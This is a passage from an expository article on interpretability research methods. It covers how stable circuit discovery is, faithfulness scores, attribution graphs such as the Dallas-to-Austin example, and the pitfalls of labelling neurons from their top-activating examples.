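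|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Sum | Average activation | 28 | 1.000 |
| Intermediate | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 16 | 0.571 |
| Low overlap | Median | Corrupted prompt | 10 | 0.086 |

Adding up the scores ranks the edges in the same order as averaging them. A circuit of 10 edges can't have an overlap score above 10 / 28 = 0.36 with one of 28, even if all ten match. The 0.086 corresponds to 3 shared edges out of 35 in total.

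The intermediate setup separates the effects of the two settings. Its 0.571 is 16 / 28, so all 16 of its edges are also in the reference circuit. Changing what replaced the signal therefore shrank the circuit without adding edges. The ten-edge circuit shares only three edges with the reference circuit, and so at most three with the intermediate one. The switch from sum to median therefore added at least seven of the ten edges. A median can change the edges this much because it ignores strong effects on a minority of prompts.

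On Greater-Than, all five setups that patched in signals from corrupted prompts had a circuit error of 0.20, with circuits of 10 to 23 edges. On the indirect-object task, the same five had an error of 0.69, with circuits of 3 to 12 edges. Such different circuits would be unlikely to have identical errors if their edges contributed much to the output, so the errors probably reflect the ablated network around them. If so, the low overlaps show how unstable the search is when it fails to find a working circuit, and are weaker evidence about circuits that do reproduce the model.

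The results for GPT-2 small are more encouraging. Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once on the Greater-Than task and collected 330 circuits. The circuits differed in many edges, but all their edges came from the same 464 of the network's 32,491. Ninety-four of those edges appeared in at least 30 per cent of the circuits, and the most frequent edge appeared in 92 per cent.

### A bar of 0.8

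Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. As a tentative guideline, they suggest calling a circuit stable only if this average is above 0.8. For two circuits of equal size, that means sharing more than eight ninths of their edges. How demanding this is depends on the size. If two circuits of k edges differ in just one, their Jaccard index is (k − 1) / (k + 1):

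| Edges in each circuit | Jaccard index when one edge differs |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.71 |
| 9 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 33 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.98 |

Two six-edge circuits that share five edges score 0.71. A circuit with fewer than ten edges can pass only if many of the redraws return exactly the same edges. This affects the study's own results, since its circuits for the instruction-trained Llama model had between 3 and 33 edges. Two circuits of 3,600 edges, however, could each contain almost 400 edges that the other lacks and still pass.

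Of the eight combinations of model and task with bootstrap results, only GPT-2 small on the verb task meets the cutoff, with a perfect 1.00. The next best scores 0.69. In the paper's comparison of settings, the GPT-2 small circuit for the verb task has a single edge under nearly every setup. A single cutoff for circuits of all sizes confuses the stability of the search with the number of edges it returns, so readers need the circuit's size beside the index. Reporting how often each edge reappears across the redraws would be even more useful. In the invented example above, it would show that A and B are stable and that the last edge varies between C and D. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all edges as equally important, and that a weighted one might reveal a stable core.

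### Different edges, the same computation

Low overlap matters less if the circuits do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether they do, using a copying task. Each prompt is a string of unrelated words in which the first five are repeated at the end, and the model has to supply the word that followed them the first time. The rule stayed the same, but the researchers drew the words from one of four frequency bands, from rare to very common in the training text, or from a mixture. They used five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and searched for a circuit three times per model for each band and for the mixture, which gave 75 circuits.

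The search method, ACDC, considers the edges one by one and removes any whose ablation barely changes the output. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands had an average Jaccard index of 0.366, only slightly below the 0.385 for two circuits from the same band. The gap was between 0.013 and 0.032 in every model and was statistically reliable, so the words do influence which edges survive. But most of the difference between circuits also appears when the search is repeated within one band. Someone who ran only one search on rare words and one on common words could mistake that variation for evidence that the model copies them by different mechanisms.

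Bayat Makou and colleagues then checked what the differing edges do. When they tested a circuit on words from another draw of the same band, its accuracy was 99.0 to 101.7 per cent of that on its own draw. They also took the edges found in all five conditions and added those found for only one band. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others, while the same number of random edges raised it by 0.010. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81 to 97 per cent of the gain on the edges' own band. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the accuracy that the edges shared by all five lacked.

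Redundancy could explain this. Suppose two routes through the network can each carry the copied word. Removing one has little effect, so ACDC discards it, and the other then becomes essential. On slightly different prompts, ACDC may discard the other route instead. The results fit this account, because the band-specific edges mostly ranked near or beyond the selection boundary on an independent measure of importance, while the fully shared edges ranked well inside it. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) makes the related logical point that if a circuit of k parts is enough, at least one such set exists, but there may be others.

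A negative result is convincing only if the tests could have found a difference. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules, chosen by the first token of the prompt. The model had to copy a word from the prompt under one rule and answer from a memorised table under the other. In six of the trained networks, ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different parts. Circuits for the two rules had a Jaccard index of 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated searches on one rule, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small networks built to have them.

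This is good evidence that low overlap does not by itself imply different mechanisms. All five Pythia models would fall short of the 0.8 guideline even within a single band, although circuits from different draws worked almost equally well. The guideline is for bootstrap redraws, however, and these were fresh draws. Whole circuits were still not fully interchangeable between bands. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1 per cent accuracy on the more common words, but circuits from the more common bands reached only 71.7 per cent on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. Their method keeps or removes an edge at all token positions together, so it could miss differences in the positions where the model uses that edge.

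The choice of task also partly explains the "one mechanism" in the title. Copying follows the same rule for rare and common words, and a smaller test on verb agreement also changed the words but kept the sentence pattern. Prompts with different structures would be a harder test of whether the mechanism stays the same.

### Variants of one task

Rai and colleagues ran that harder test. Besides the indirect-object variants described earlier, they wrote variants of three other tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant using 600 prompts, then tested it on 200 prompts from another variant. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit was less faithful on the new variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than the estimated noise.

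| Task | Pairs of variants | Both circuits transfer | One transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Which object is in which box | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The sequence task resembles the copying task of Bayat Makou and colleagues, and there every circuit transferred, so the two studies agree where they overlap. The most striking failure was on the box questions. A circuit found in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Researchers who tested only first-object questions could have reported 0.93 for the whole task.

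Three quarters of the pairs come from the box task, so the totals mostly reflect that task. The noise estimate came from redrawing the test prompts, so it leaves out the variation that a new set of discovery prompts would cause, which may explain some of the 86 one-way results. The pairs in which neither circuit transfers are better evidence for separate mechanisms, but there are only seven of them.

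Here too, overlap was a weak guide to function. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that did not transfer at all, so overlap alone could not distinguish two-way from one-way transfer. Testing each circuit on the other's prompts measures transfer directly.

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts before averaging the scores. Their method represents each prompt by the edges that matter most on it, groups similar prompts and looks for a circuit in each group. In all seven cases where neither circuit transferred, the method put the two variants mostly into different groups. In four of the seven, the resulting circuits also clearly specialised in different variants. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. The method can suggest that a dataset contains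 two mechanisms, but a researcher would still have to confirm this with a transfer test.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Transfer tests and stability checks both rely on faithfulness to recognise a good circuit. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues examined whether faithfulness does identify good circuits. Four of their fourteen tasks used language models with published circuits, including the indirect-object circuit, and the other ten used small networks built to carry out a known computation. They ran four discovery methods 30 times each on every task, which produced 1,680 circuits, all cut to the size of the published or known circuit for their task.

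The researchers measured faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts. On 100 other prompts, they checked how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model (or, for Greater-Than, a correct answer). They then compared pairs of circuits from the same method and task. On the four language-model tasks, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method.

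The errors behind those percentages were small. In the misranked pairs, choosing by faithfulness lost an average of 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, or one or two prompts in a hundred. Many of these pairs could change order on another set of test prompts. The two measures can also disagree without either being wrong, since a circuit may match the model's probabilities well and still give a different answer when two options are close.

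Larger errors occurred among the further circuits that Geng and colleagues made by swapping edges or heads in and out of the published ones. Ranking by faithfulness put 2,879 pairs of these circuits in the wrong order on the language-model tasks, and in 333 of those pairs the higher-ranked circuit was at least five points worse. For these figures, both faithfulness and the behavioural test used resample ablation. When the researchers measured faithfulness with zero ablation instead, the errors were more frequent and larger, but the behavioural test still used resampling, so part of the disagreement comes from using two kinds of ablation.

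They suspect that ablation distorts the comparison, because the retained parts receive signals they would not get in the intact network. One circuit may be less affected by the replacements than the other. To test this, they chose 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness had misranked on two separate sets of prompts. For each pair, they restored the original signals on some of the edges outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, some choice of edges corrected the ranking on both sets. The search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, so some success was likely, but in 60 pairs restoring about 5 per cent of the eligible groups of edges was enough. The replaced signals evidently contributed to these errors. The result does not give researchers a better score, since the restored signals may supply information that the circuit could not compute by itself.

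Geng and colleagues also note that their behavioural test can't identify a mechanism, because a circuit can give the right answers without being the computation that the model uses. In one of their constructed networks, the known computation, tested as a circuit of 177 edges, agreed with the full network on 97.8 per cent of test answers. EAP-IG returned 30 different circuits of the same size that averaged 100 per cent agreement.

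## Attribution graphs: what a map of one prompt supports

Whereas the circuits discussed so far summarise many prompts, an attribution graph maps just one. It shows which features are active on that prompt and estimates how strongly they influence one another and the output. Anthropic published the method in two companion papers in March 2025, and several other groups have since reimplemented it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model. Because each graph covers one prompt, it doesn't average away differences between prompts, but readers may mistake it for a description of how the model handles a whole type of question.

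### How the graph is made

The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has only a few features active at a time, but it learns to reproduce the feed-forward layers' outputs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

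Replacing the feed-forward layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model, a readable but imperfect copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested the best copy of a smaller, 18-layer model on tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. The copy's top prediction matched the original's on 50 per cent of them. The transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent for that model and 21.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

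For each prompt they study, the researchers then correct the copy. They add error nodes, which supply the difference between the transcoder's output and the real output. They also freeze the attention patterns (which tokens each head attends to) and the scaling factors that normalise the activations, keeping both as they were in the original run. The corrected copy, called the local replacement model, has exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The error nodes would make the outputs match even if the transcoder were poor, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

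With these parts frozen, the edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight. If the activation is 3 and the weight is 0.5, the edge contributes 1.5 to the second feature's input, which is the sum of all such edges. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to an error node ends there.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so an algorithm prunes it, keeping the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group features with similar roles by hand into supernodes and draw a diagram of those. They then intervene on the original model by turning a group of features down or up, and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues chose the labels and groups before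 they measured these effects.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that the model uses two routes together, one that goes from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, and a memorised shortcut from Dallas directly to Austin. On the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes naming a capital. That group and the Texas features together activate a "say Austin" group, which raises the logit for "Austin".

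The researchers then inhibited each group in the original model. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model output other state capitals instead. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model output answers that were not capitals.

Their most specific test used a second graph, made from the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", to find the features for California. When they turned the Texas features down and the California features up on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, changing the state should not have produced the matching capital. Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, but needed larger changes to the activations.

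This is good evidence that a representation of the state affects the answer on this prompt. It does not show how much the answer depends on the two-step route versus the shortcut, or whether the balance is the same for less famous cities.

### Replacement and completeness

Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through readable features instead of error nodes. To calculate them, Ameisen and colleagues divide the absolute size of each edge into a node by the total for that node, so the shares add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it.

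Suppose a feature supplies 80 per cent of the input to the output node and an error node supplies 20 per cent. The feature itself gets 70 per cent of its input from a token in the prompt and 30 per cent from another error node. (These numbers are invented.)

- The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that runs from the prompt's tokens through features. Here it is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.
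- The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, averaged with more weight for the more influential nodes. With a weight of 1 for the output and 0.8 for the feature, it is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7) / 1.8 = 0.76.

Completeness is the more lenient score because it counts every explained step, even on a path that traces back to an error node. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) reports both scores for a Dallas graph made from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. The full graph scored 0.72 for replacement and 0.90 for completeness. After Birardi reduced it to a readable set of labelled groups, the scores fell to 0.57 and 0.83. The replacement score of 0.57 means that 43 per cent of the influence on the answer "Austin" in the simplified graph comes from error nodes or removed features.

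Pruning forces the same compromise. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph of one prompt, which asks the model to complete an acronym, to four different sizes:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph simple enough to read at a glance has therefore lost a lot of information. The published diagrams are even simpler, and Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score them because they often omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features for "this is a maths problem".

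Both scores are calculated inside the local replacement model, so a graph can score highly even if the original model computes its answer differently. They also use absolute sizes, so a feature that pushes against the answer counts as much as one that supports it.

### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", and that the published cases are successes. Even in those cases, the findings cover only a small fraction of what the model does. They call the examples existence proofs and a biased sample. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere, but say they cannot guarantee it.

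Ameisen and colleagues describe several ways attribution graphs fail. When a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt", the model answers "Sally". The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not why an attention head attended to it, because the attention patterns are frozen. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph similarly traces the answer "B" to a feature marking that option, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. When the model refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals, the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

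Failures like these make it hard to say how common a mechanism is. Before Claude 3.5 Haiku writes the second line of a rhyming couplet, it sometimes activates features for a word that could end the line. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned the rhyme, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word. The one-half figure therefore depends on both how often the model plans and how often the tool can detect planning.

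### What is exact about one prompt, and what is not

The result of a specified intervention on one prompt has no sampling error. Repeating it with the same model and prompt, and changing the same features by the same amount at the same layers, will give the same logits apart from tiny rounding differences. A confidence interval would therefore add nothing to the statement that this particular swap made the model answer "Sacramento".

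The explanation of the result is less secure than the result itself. In a study of the sum 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The model may have added 9 to 9, which gives a number ending in 8, and left the tens digit alone. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. Both outputs are exact measurements, but the explanation fits only the first, so it can't be taken literally, as the researchers themselves warn.

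Five things remain uncertain in a claim about a single prompt, even when its numbers are exact.

As with the pairs of prompts in activation patching, swapping Texas for California misses any feature that does the same job for both states. Setting a group of features to a negative multiple of its usual value, as Lindsey and colleagues did, is a different and stronger change than switching it off. A graph made without a comparison prompt also misses features whose inactivity matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which it suppresses when it recognises a name. These features are inactive on a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, so they do not appear in the graph. The researchers found them by comparing such questions with ones about an invented "Michael Batkin".

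**The replacement error.** The original model may not work like the copy. Ameisen and colleagues compared how strongly one feature influences another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. They also made the same change in both models and compared the effects in later layers. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so a single link in a graph is more reliable than a long chain.

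Interventions on the original model help with this, though less than they appear to. The usual technique holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer. Effects on features before that layer automatically agree with the graph's direct edges, so only effects on later features and the output test the graph. Lindsey and colleagues regard the output as the most important check for this reason. They also typically tried several layers for an intervention and used the one with the largest effect.

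A feature may be missing from a published diagram because it had no influence, because pruning removed it for having too little influence, or because the researchers left it out to keep the diagram simple. A reader can't tell which without the full graph.

"Texas" is somebody's label for a group of features, and changing the label would not change the measured effect. For small sums, Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels against all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and they found numerous mistakes in the labels they had based only on examples of text.

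The graph of one prompt does not show whether the model treats similar prompts in the same way. This is difficult to check even when the output stays the same. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A researcher who wants to follow the "say 'during'" group of features across prompts must therefore decide for each prompt which features belong to it.

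### How many prompts rule out exceptions

The last of these uncertainties can be put into numbers if the prompts are a random sample. Suppose that a mechanism is absent on a share p of the prompts in some population. If a researcher draws n prompts at random, the probability that all of them show the mechanism is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of exceptions is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

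p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Random prompts, all showing the mechanism | Upper bound on the rate of exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A mechanism found on one prompt could still be absent on most others. If it were absent on 95 per cent of prompts, a single random draw would still show it one time in twenty. Twenty successes in a row are much stronger evidence, but they are still compatible with the mechanism being absent on one prompt in eight. When a larger sample of n prompts shows the mechanism every time, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of prompts without it is about 3 / n, so halving the bound takes twice as many prompts.

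The bound applies only to the population the researcher drew the prompts from. Testing the Dallas sentence with twenty randomly chosen American cities would support a claim about that template but not about the wider task. The formula also assumes that the researcher can tell without error whether each prompt shows the mechanism, and the poems show that this is optimistic.

Hand-picked prompts do not support even the 95 per cent bound. Suppose the mechanism is present on only 30 per cent of prompts. Five randomly chosen prompts would all show it only about once in 400 samples, so five successes would be strong evidence that the true share is higher. But a researcher who tries 40 prompts and publishes five that work would find at least five more than 99 per cent of the time. The published examples would look the same in both cases. To interpret them, a reader needs to know how many prompts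 the researcher tried, how the researcher chose them and what happened on the others.

Lindsey and colleagues selected for cases where the tool gave them insight, which isn't quite the same as selecting for a particular mechanism. Their one-quarter figure is closer to a success rate for the method, judged by the people who developed it. It can't be used to estimate how often the model reasons in two steps, plans, or does anything else in the case studies.

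### The case for studying one prompt

One example can be enough to challenge a claim that something never happens. The Dallas prompt is enough to challenge the claim that language models never compute an intermediate fact before answering, even if the model used a shortcut on a thousand other prompts. It doesn't show how often models compute such facts, and it is only as reliable as its measurements, which are subject to the uncertainties about comparison, replacement and labelling.

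Graphs of single prompts can also suggest hypotheses nobody had thought to test. Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to choose a rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line. But for a couplet ending in "rabbit", the graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line had begun. The researchers then replaced these features with one for "green" at various positions. The replacement affected the final word only at the line break, a much more specific result than the graph alone could give. A search that averaged over many poems might well have missed this planning, because the planned words differ from poem to poem.

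In other cases, an investigator wants to know only what happened on a single prompt. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, give the examples of a medical system that recommends surgery for one patient and an autonomous vehicle that takes one wrong action. A summary of the system's usual behaviour may be of little help in such cases.

### The Dallas prompt in other models

Other researchers have since repeated the Dallas study in different models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind jointly reviewed the method in 2025. They report a graph of Gemma-2-2B completing "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The graph contained the intermediate step through Texas and also shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin. They add that in many other cases error nodes were too common for them to trace the important parts.

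In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the influence of individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of using a transcoder. This removes the error nodes, because neurons are already part of the model. On the Dallas question they found 257 influential neurons and selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. The 23 fell into six groups that match those found earlier in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The researchers knew the earlier result and chose fewer than a tenth of the neurons, which makes the match less surprising. Their interventions are better evidence, since changing five of the six groups altered the model's top answer in the expected way. Changing the "state" group did not alter it.

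Arora and colleagues then took the most influential neuron in the "say a capital" group and tested it on 50 questions of the same type. Steering this neuron alone could change the top answer from the capital to the state for most of them. This is a population claim about a stated set of prompts, and the 50 questions included exceptions that the Dallas prompt alone could not have revealed.

### Probe prompts and a known mechanism

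Birardi's method, probe prompting, uses other prompts to label the features in a graph of one prompt. A language model writes variations on the prompt's concepts, and the method measures how each feature responds to them. Features that respond similarly are grouped into a supernode. When he compared the Dallas graph with its Oakland counterpart, 25 of the 39 Dallas features carried over. These were mostly in early layers, at layer 6.3 of 26 on average, and the rest averaged layer 16.4.

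The 64 per cent that carried over does not measure how often the mechanism generalises, because a feature that promotes "Austin" should be inactive when the answer is "Sacramento". The two-step route could be the same in both cases even though its last features differ. The comparison also covers only one pair of prompts and measures only which features are active. Birardi and Paulo, in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, later added the missing interventions, with 45,596 swaps between entities in Gemma-2-2B across four areas of factual knowledge. They report that the labelled supernodes had the predicted effect in all four. That is far more evidence than one swap from Texas to California. But using 45,596 as n in the formula above would be wrong, because swaps that share prompts or features are not independent, and an effect can hold for an area as a whole while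 failing on some of its prompts.

The interpretability company Goodfire tried attribution graphs on a task that researchers already understood. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* uses the Greater-Than task, with prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier work on GPT-2 small had found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote those after it. Goodfire made a graph of the 1711 sentence, selected the features with the strongest influence on the ten most likely answers, and then measured those features' effects with about 100 starting years.

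Several features were much narrower or cruder than they appeared on the 1711 prompt. One affected the answer only when the starting year was 1711, and another only for years from 1706 to 1714. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it would favour 62 even after 90. All three help on the original prompt, and a reader of that graph could reasonably have labelled each of them "greater than". Goodfire measured each feature separately, so the comparison doesn't show how they work together. The company also lists choosing features from a single prompt as a limitation, and suggests that combining scores from several prompts might remove some distracting features and bring the result closer to the known mechanism.

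### Circuits for a single question

Wu and Barez look for single-prompt explanations without a replacement model. Their query circuits consist of connections in the original network, found with the same kind of edge scores that other researchers average over a dataset. Since ordinary faithfulness is unstable on single prompts, they use a bounded score. They divide the gap between the circuit's score and the model's by the difference that corrupting the prompt makes to the model's score, then subtract the result from 1 and replace any negative value with 0. If the model scores 0.8 on a question and 0.2 on the corrupted version, a circuit that scores 0.5 on the question gets 1 − 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. The bound prevents a few extreme values from dominating an average, but every circuit whose gap is larger than the difference made by corruption gets 0, no matter how much larger it is.

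Wu and Barez searched for circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They searched ten times for each question, once with the original wording and nine times with paraphrases, and kept the circuit that scored best on the original. Circuits chosen this way, with 1.3 per cent of the network's connections, had an average score of about 0.6. With the original wording alone, they needed about half of the connections to score as well. A small circuit that roughly reproduces the answer therefore exists for a typical question, but part of the best circuit's score could be due to luck, and a single search may return a quite different circuit.

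One comparison in GPT-2 small covered circuits found from one indirect-object prompt and from others of the same type, along with a circuit based on an average over 1,000 prompts. Each circuit had 500 of the model's 32,491 edges, and 66 edges appeared in every circuit. Unrelated circuits of that size would have almost no edges common to all of them, so the 66 probably reflect something the model does across these prompts. The other 434 edges in each circuit varied with the prompt used for the search.

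### From a trace to an algorithm

The joint review compares attribution graphs to "execution traces", which record what a program did on one run. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. Graphs of single sums contain features that work like entries in a lookup table, each responding to certain combinations of digits. Other researchers studied many sums together and found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometric operations. The review suggests that transcoders may break up this structure because their training rewards preserving information but not its geometry. If so, collecting more graphs would not be enough to recover it. Two possible remedies, which the review leaves to future work, are methods for merging the graphs of many prompts and replacement models that preserve the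 relationships between inputs.

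## Naming a neuron from its strongest examples

Researchers usually name a neuron or feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most, and many labels in attribution graphs begin this way. They run the model over a large dataset, record how strongly the neuron responds to each text or image, and sort the inputs by that number. A person or a language model then looks at the top-activating examples, often no more than a few dozen, and writes down what they have in common. Readers tend to apply the resulting label to everything the neuron does, although most of its responses are weaker and nobody may have looked at them.

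### Below the top of the list

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, describes a neuron in a language model that responds to the Titanic. In Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, he adds that its weaker activations bring in stories of other voyages, as well as steam engines and other technologies of the era. To see what this does to the label, suppose that a researcher has 10,000 excerpts of text, of which 100 are about the Titanic and 200 activate the neuron. (These numbers are invented.)

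| Activations counted | Excerpts | About the Titanic | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80% of the maximum | 20 | 20 | 100% | 20% |
| Above 50% of the maximum | 60 | 52 | 87% | 52% |
| All | 200 | 80 | 40% | 80% |

Precision is the share of the activating excerpts that fit the label, and recall is the share of the excerpts fitting the label that activate the neuron. (Some researchers treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity, which swaps the two terms.) The label fits all of the top 20 excerpts, but someone who reads only those learns nothing about recall, because excerpts about the Titanic that don't activate the neuron never appear on the list.

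How much this matters depends on how the neuron is used. If an engineer used it as an alarm for text about the Titanic, a high threshold would miss four in five excerpts about the ship, while with a threshold of zero, three in five alarms would be false. According to Scott Alexander's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* on Astral Codex Ten, features from sparse autoencoders can disappoint in a similar way. A feature that researchers thought meant "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

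It still makes sense to concentrate on strong activations, because the model depends on them most. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, using Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they ablated the weakest 92.2 per cent of the model's neuron activations on each run, its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They conclude that neurons have most of their influence at the extremes of their range, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

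So a label that fits only the strong activations may still cover most of what the neuron contributes. But the 2.9 per cent increase is an average, and it could include large errors on a few kinds of text. A rare use of a neuron can also be important to the model without appearing among the neuron's strongest examples. Tigges and colleagues document a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second mode for tornadoes, which a labeller with twenty examples about Colorado could easily miss.

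### Feature absorption

The sparse autoencoder itself can also cause low recall, because its training rewards keeping few entries active. Suppose one entry stands for "begins with S" and another for "snake". Both should be active on the word "snake". But since "snake" always begins with S, the autoencoder can build the S direction into the "snake" entry and leave the general entry at zero. The reconstruction is just as good with one fewer active entry. Researchers call this feature absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

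The top examples for the general "begins with S" entry might be "salt", "seven" and "silver". They all fit the label, so the list would not show that the entry stays inactive on "snake". To find this gap, a researcher has to collect words beginning with S and check which of them fail to activate the entry.

An overall recall figure can also hide the problem. If the specific entries absorb 5 words out of 100, overall recall is 95 per cent, but recall for those five words is zero. A monitor that relied on the general feature would miss those five words every time.

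### A different dataset, a different label

A neuron's strongest examples also depend on the dataset they come from. In a 2021 study of BERT, an early language model from Google, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the same neuron seemed to encode one concept when they looked at its top examples in one dataset, and a different concept in another. They called this an interpretability illusion. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list it among the reasons researchers moved away from studying individual neurons.

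Suppose a neuron responds to a person's name followed by a number. Its strongest examples might all be dates of birth in an encyclopaedia, points scored in sports reports, and lengths of prison sentences in court reports. Three researchers, each using a different one of these sources, could each propose a precise label and confirm it on fresh text from the same source. They would discover that all three labels are too narrow only by testing them on each other's text.

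This invented neuron has a simple description that covers all three datasets, but a real neuron might have several unrelated uses, or behave in a way that no short phrase captures. If testing on more datasets shows that a label fails, someone still has to work out what should replace it. For small sums, Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels against every possible input. That isn't possible for ordinary text, so a label for a language neuron is only known to hold for the datasets it was tested on.

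### The neuron for cats and cars

Even with the dataset fixed, two people can read the same top examples differently. The best-known case is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google introduced in 2014. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an influential paper on circuits in vision models, describes it as "one neuron that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs" (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*). The neuron became a standard example of polysemanticity, in which one neuron has several unrelated meanings. It also helped persuade researchers that networks pack unrelated concepts together and that separating those concepts would require tools such as sparse autoencoders.

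In his 2026 essay, Cammarata rejects that reading. He describes returning to a grid of cat and car images that he had seen hundreds of times, and for once asking what single thing they might show. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *I Can See Everything*, he writes that "almost instantly it was obvious" that the neuron detects V shapes. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle.

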